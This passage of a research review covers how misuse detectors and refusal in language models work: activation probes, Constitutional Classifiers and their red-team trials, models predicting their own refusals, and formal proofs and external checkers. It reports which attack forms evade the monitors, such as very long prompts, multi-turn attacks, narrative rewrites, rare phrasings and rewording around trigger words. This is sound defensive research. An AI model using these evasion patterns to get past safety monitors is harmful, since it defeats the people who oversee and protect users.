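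| Error | Averaging probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses short attack requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses attacks spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Misses attacks rewritten as narratives | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Flags harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Flags ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

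The averaging probe fails on long prompts because it takes the mean score of all tokens. Suppose an attack's 100 tokens score +5 each, and the 900,000 tokens of ordinary code around them score −1 each. The mean is almost exactly −1, so the probe misses the attack. The chosen probe averages the scores within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, which here is +5.

Taking the highest score risks false alarms, because a long harmless prompt gives the probe hundreds of thousands of chances to score high by accident. One design of this type flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. Training on long prompts also works, but it cost 22 times as much.

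The chosen probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model judges. Sending the 8% of requests with the most uncertain probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Gemini alone, although the error bars were wide. The narrative attacks remained hard for every good method, which limits how far these results extend to inputs designed to avoid detection.

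Anthropic's system also combines a probe with a language model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on activations from all of Claude's layers to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe monitors both the request and the response as Claude writes it. Suspicious exchanges go to a separate classifier, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block the response.

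In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the full system flagged 0.05%. The full system needed about a fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier that read every exchange. In about 198,000 attempts to defeat the system, testers found one serious weakness.

The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), read only text. It increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. The probe contributed little to the improvement in flag rate since then. In the 2026 comparison, a system of the earlier type flagged 0.073% of traffic, and a two-stage system without a probe flagged 0.036%. The probe's clearest benefit was reducing compute to about an eighth of what the two-stage system used.

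The probe also made different mistakes from the text classifiers, so combining it with a text classifier caught more harmful exchanges than combining two text classifiers. The probe did worse when it read fewer layers, so the best detector was neither a direction at one layer nor a circuit of heads. For detection, the right level of description may be whichever gives the fewest errors.

Cunningham and colleagues call the share of blocked traffic a refusal rate, but their system blocks an exchange because it looks harmful, whether or not Claude would have refused. The figures therefore don't measure how well the probe would predict Claude's own refusals. A flag rate also isn't an error rate, since some of the flagged exchanges were presumably harmful.

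### Predicting from behaviour alone

An alternative to reading a model's activations is to ask the model whether it will refuse. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, gave four models 300 requests, ranging from clearly safe to clearly harmful, in several wordings. Each model predicted whether it would refuse each request, then received the same request in a new conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted correctly 95.7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 93.0%, GPT-5.2 88.9% and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0%. Most of Llama's errors were predictions of refusals that didn't happen.

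These figures look as good as those of many probes, but most of the requests were easy to classify. Two-thirds came from the three least harmful of five levels, and even at the third level the refusal rate was 0.3%. At the fourth level it was 57%. If models refuse nearly everything at the fifth level and almost nothing at the first two, a rule that uses no information from the model and predicts refusal for the two most harmful levels would be right about 93% of the time.

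The models' predictions were much less accurate for requests they refused only some of the time, with accuracies between 56% and 79%. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because no method can perfectly predict a response that varies between runs from the request alone. The models' stated confidence was sometimes a good guide to accuracy. Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest confidence for 85% of requests and was right on 98.3% of them, but Llama was right on only 76.3% of its highest-confidence predictions.

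Asking the model whether it would refuse needs no access to its activations, so it also works for closed models. However, it requires an extra response for each request, whereas a probe uses activations the model already computes. A developer can also let the model answer and check the result, which is more reliable than any prediction if the response does no harm before the developer checks it. A probe is most useful when there are too many responses to check or when a developer needs to act before the model finishes.

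Researchers would need to compare a probe with the model's own predictions and a text classifier on the same requests to show that the probe is useful for predicting refusal. The most informative requests would be harmful ones that the model sometimes answers and harmless ones that it sometimes refuses, because a harm label already predicts the outcome for the rest.

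## What can be guaranteed from each description

A probe that correctly predicts refusal on every request in a test set may still be wrong about a new request. A developer who promises that a model will refuse a whole class of requests is also making a claim about requests nobody has tried. Tests, statistics and proofs support such promises to very different degrees.

### Tests, statistical bounds and proofs

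Suppose a model refuses all of 100 harmful requests. This tested regularity suggests, but does not guarantee, that the model will refuse similar requests. If the developer drew the requests at random from a larger population, the result also gives a statistical bound on how often the model fails in that population. A proof covers every request in a specified set, including any that a random sample would almost never contain.

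The statistical bound is easy to derive. If the model fails on a share π of the population, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent draws is (1 − π)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the formula for small clinical trials in which no patient suffers harm. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for π gives the 95% upper limit:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

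For n = 100 the limit is 2.95%. That is a weak assurance for a widely used model, because a failure rate at that limit means about 30,000 failures in a million harmful requests. To lower the limit to one in a million, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure.

The limit also applies only to requests drawn the same way as the test requests, so random testing gives no bound for inputs that people choose to cause a failure. Suppose one odd phrasing always gets past refusal but makes up only a billionth of the population. A hundred random tests will almost certainly miss it, and the 3% limit will be correct, but someone who knows the phrasing will still succeed every time.

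Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from a small test by estimating the probability of a harmful answer to each request. This probability can be above zero even if the model has never given a harmful answer. The highest probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of requests grows, so the researchers fit a line to the ten highest (on a transformed scale) and extend it. When they forecast the risk at 90,000 requests from a test of 900, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

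A developer could use such forecasts to decide whether a model needs more work before release. But these estimates do not set an upper limit on the risk, and the method underestimated the risk from the worst request about a third of the time. The method also assumes that later requests come from the same source as the test requests, and that users do not adapt their requests to the model's answers.

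### Bounding what the description leaves out

A description of the mechanism could in principle cover untested requests, provided that it also limits the effect of everything it omits. Suppose a network computes a refusal score and refuses whenever the score is above zero. Researchers have described one part of the network and proved that it adds at least 4 to the score for every request in some set. If they can also prove that the rest of the network never subtracts more than 3, then

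score ≥ 4 − 3 = 1

and the network refuses every request in the set. If the best limit they can prove for the rest is 10, they know only that the score is at least −6, and nothing follows about refusal. This is true even if the rest of the network never in fact subtracts more than 2.

A description that works under intervention may still give no guarantee. When researchers swap or remove the described part, they learn what it does while the rest of the network behaves as it does on the tested requests. The rest may behave differently on another request, even if the description scores perfectly on a sample of interchange interventions. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that safety guarantees may fail unexpectedly when they rest on incomplete understanding.

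Knowing how the omitted parts relate to each other can make a guarantee provable. Suppose the rest of the network consists of two components that can each subtract up to 3 but are never active on the same request. A proof that bounds them separately has to allow for a loss of 6, so it fails because 4 − 6 is below zero. A proof that uses the fact that they are never active together only has to allow for a loss of 3, so it succeeds.

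### Compact proofs in tiny transformers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned explanations of this kind into proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one layer, one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 parameters. With only about 17 million possible inputs, the researchers could prove a model's exact accuracy by running it on all of them, but that proof is as long as the whole calculation. They wanted to know how much shorter a proof could be if it used an understanding of the mechanism.

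The head attends more to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each step up, and copies the number it attends to. The researchers first showed that the model must be right on an input if it is right on certain simpler inputs, which contain at most three different numbers. This greatly reduced the number of cases to check. In shorter proofs, they also replaced parts of the model with approximations and assumed the worst case for whatever the approximations left out.

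| Proof | Accuracy guaranteed, on average | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use the attention pattern to group inputs | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, but limit related terms separately | 34.9% | 2 million |

The second proof takes about one four-millionth of the computation of the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The last two rows show the effect of bounding related components together. When two terms depend on the same number, bounding them separately lets that number take a different value in each, which can't happen in the real model. Bounding them together doubled the guarantee with about the same amount of computation.

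The main obstacle was small errors with no known pattern. In one attempt, the researchers approximated each of three matrices that the model multiplies together. Each approximation was close, but they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was trivial.

### Testing rival explanations with proofs

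In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used the method to compare explanations. They trained 100 networks with one hidden layer to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier teams had proposed different mechanisms for this task, and Wu and colleagues proposed a third that builds on both.

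Their proof uses an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. For each input, it compares the margin by which the idealised network scores the right answer above any other against the largest possible difference between the real network's scores and the idealised ones. If the margin is larger, the real network must also be right. In the earlier example, the margin was 4 and the largest possible difference was 3.

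Proofs based on the new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to run every input. For about half of the networks, they guaranteed nothing. The researchers examined the networks where the proofs failed and found gaps in their explanation, since many of these networks did not follow the proposed mechanism.

One of the earlier explanations gave no useful bound for any network, although its proponents had supported it with interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network that the explanation could not fit, and the results still favored the explanation, so such interventions are weak evidence for it. A failed proof is also only weak evidence against an explanation, because its writers may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi nevertheless recommend compact proofs as a test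 for any causal explanation, since an accurate and simple one should give a tight bound with little computation.

### From thousands of parameters to millions

Researchers wrote these proofs by hand for each task, which would be impractical for a chat model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to generate them automatically. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but it uses one set of features to reconstruct the activations of many layers at once. The proof follows the reconstruction through the network and limits how far it can drift from the real activations:

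error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error

K is the most that a layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. Suppose K is 2 for every layer and each layer adds a new error of 0.1. After four layers, the upper limit on the total error is 1.5. After 32 layers, the depth of Llama-3.1-8B, it is over 400 million. The actual error may stay small throughout, but we could not prove that this way.

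In experiments on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the method gave a useful bound for a single MLP layer but none for the whole model. Much of the error came from features that interact inside a neuron. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplied on average only 30% of a neuron's total feature input. Training the crosscoder to reduce interactions raised this share to 80% but increased its reconstruction error by about a fifth. Fewer interactions make the proof shorter and tighter, so the choice of features can affect what researchers can prove.

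A chat model with 8 billion parameters is about a million times larger than the transformers of Gross and colleagues and about 240 times larger than the story model. It also has far more possible inputs. None of these studies concerns refusal, and the one whose model is closest in size gives no guarantee for that model as a whole.

### Circuits that provably match the model

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that a circuit gives nearly the same output as the full network for every input in a small region. They use a verifier, a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a definition of an unacceptable output, and determines whether any input in the set could produce such an output. To check a circuit, they connect it and the full network to the same input and define "unacceptable" as the two outputs differing by more than a chosen limit.

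They tested the method on small image classifiers and looked for circuits of neurons or image filters. Each region contained every slight alteration of some sample images. The usual method, which checks a circuit only on samples, found circuits of similar size very quickly, but most of them did not match the network throughout the region:

| Images | Sampled circuits that match throughout | Average size, sampled and proved | Time, sampled and proved |
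|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16 and 19 filters | 0.2 seconds and 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 29 and 30 filters | 0.1 seconds and 17 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 13 and 16 neurons | 0.3 seconds and 10 minutes |
| Runways (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 6 and 7 filters | 0.01 seconds and 3 minutes |

All the proved circuits matched throughout, by construction. Researchers who study refusal circuits use the sampling approach, so their circuits may be equally fragile, but nobody has run this comparison on refusal.

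Hadad and colleagues also proved results about when a circuit is as small as it can be. Removing one part at a time is not enough to show that a circuit meets this standard. Suppose three parts each carry the value 1, and the network computes first − second + third, which is 1. Removing any single part changes the answer to 0 or 2, so all three look essential. But removing the first two together leaves the answer at 1, because they cancel each other. A refusal circuit could also contain an attention head and another component that cancels it, and removing them one at a time would make both seem necessary.

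A guarantee can also cover the procedure researchers use to find a circuit. *Certified Circuits* (2026) presents a method that proves a circuit would stay the same after a limited number of changes to the set of examples used to find it. This could help with lists of safety heads, which sometimes change with the choice of prompts. But a stable circuit doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse harmful requests.

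The same limit applies to a circuit that provably matches its network. If the network complies with a harmful request, so will the circuit. Guaranteeing refusal would require a second proof that the circuit always refuses. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a similar two-part proof. It proves that a simplified network has the desired property and that the simplified network allows for everything the original could do, so the original must have the property too.

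### A programme for bounding discarded detail

Any proof for a large model will have to discard most of the detail. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this with ideas from renormalisation, a framework in physics for replacing a detailed description with a coarser one while tracking which details still matter. An interpretability method built this way would return a small set of features, rank them by importance and limit the influence of everything else. The goal is to guarantee that changes to the discarded detail alone cannot alter a chosen behaviour by more than a fixed amount. This would be a quantitative version of Woodward's conditional irrelevance.

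In physics, renormalisation usually relies on things mostly affecting what is near them. It's unclear what "near" means inside a neural network, or along which scale researchers should make the description coarser, and Greenspan and colleagues treat both as open questions. Their paper is a research agenda that doesn't yet give bounds for any model, and they expect the first rigorous results in toy models. Despite its title, they consider a probabilistic bound reasonably achievable and a strict one the ideal.

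Another option is to give up worst-case limits and estimate typical behaviour from the weights. Gross and colleagues suggested this to avoid compounding errors. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a method that estimates a network's average loss without running it on inputs, using much less computation than random sampling. If the method worked for trained models, it might reveal failures too rare to appear in tests. So far the evidence comes from wide networks with random weights, and an average gives no protection against a deliberately chosen input.

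### What each account would have to prove

To guarantee refusal from the direction account, a researcher would have to prove that every request in the set pushes the value along the direction above some threshold, and that nothing else in the residual stream can prevent refusal once the value is above it. Adding and removing the direction on test prompts does not prove either claim. The results of Wollschläger and colleagues count against the second claim in Gemma 2 2B, so a proof for that model would need to include more directions or limit how much the other directions can affect refusal.

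One advantage of the direction account is that researchers can work on the two claims separately. The second concerns only the layers after the point where they measure the direction, so they could prove it once and reuse the proof for many sets of requests. The first is probably harder to prove because it requires an explanation of how the model recognises harm, which the direction account does not supply.

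The head-circuit account is meant to provide that explanation. A proof would have to show that the gate responds to every request in the set, that the amplifiers respond strongly enough to the gate, and that the remaining heads and MLPs cannot cancel the result. In Qwen3-8B, most of the later heads' signal remains without the gate, so most of the score would be in the remainder that the proof has to bound.

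On the distributed account, a proof would have to show that no request in the set makes too many parts miss the harm. Suppose ten parts each add 1 to a score when they detect harm, and the model refuses at 4. It fails to refuse a harmful request only if seven or more parts miss it. If each part misses 10% of harmful requests independently of the others, the model fails on about nine in a million. But if all ten parts respond to the same word, rewording the request to avoid that word can make them all miss it. Redundancy makes a guarantee easier only if the parts fail for different reasons, and the experiments on backups do not show that they do.

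A proof based on any of these descriptions would apply only to one fixed set of weights. Anyone who fine-tuned the model would need to check the proof again and might need to find a new one.

### Refusal of what?

A more basic objection is that nobody has a formal definition of "harmful". The method of Gross and colleagues can establish any property that has a formal specification. Their task was easy to specify because the right answer is the largest number. The verifier that Hadad and colleagues used also needs exact definitions of the inputs and of an unacceptable output. No formula captures whether a question about picking locks is harmful, because that depends on who is asking and why.

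A developer could let a classifier define harm. The theorem would then guarantee only that the model refuses every request the classifier flags, and would not cover harmful requests the classifier misses. The required output is also hard to define. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) detects refusals by matching fixed patterns of words, and cautions that the resulting rates do not establish that a model's answers are safe.

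One option is to prove a narrower guarantee, covering only versions of a particular harmful request with some tokens replaced. If the request has 20 tokens and the model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, about the size of Llama 3's, replacing any one token gives 2.56 million versions, and a developer could run them all. Replacing any two gives about 3 trillion, and there are about 10^102 possible requests of that length. Beyond one or two replacements, a guarantee would need a proof that uses the mechanism.

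Many of these replacements would make the request harmless, such as "cake" for "bomb", and the model should not refuse harmless requests. So the developer would have to list replacements that preserve the meaning, such as synonyms and misspellings. Ten choices for each of the 20 tokens would still give 10^20 requests. This set is exactly defined but far too large to test, so it would be a sensible first target for a compact proof about refusal.

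One could try to prove that the model gives at least 90% probability to opening with a refusal. This would be much easier than a proof about the whole response, which would have to cover every way the response could continue. But it might not be very useful, since the fine-tuned model that Tian et al. studied often met this standard and then complied anyway.

Another reply is to enforce safety outside the model. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* surveys several systems that do this with formal methods. Some check conversations against rules about the order of events. Others write an agent's intended actions as logical constraints and check them before it acts, or check where it may send data. If the rule is that customer records never leave the company, a correct checker that controls every outgoing message can enforce it. The guarantee depends on the checker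 and the rule, so researchers don't need to know how the model refuses.

This seems the more promising approach for agents, because their actions can often be described exactly. It helps less with harmful text, because a formal rule against dangerous advice needs the same missing definition. Anthropic's deployed filters instead rely on a trained probe and classifier, so testing can measure how often they fail but cannot prove that they never will.
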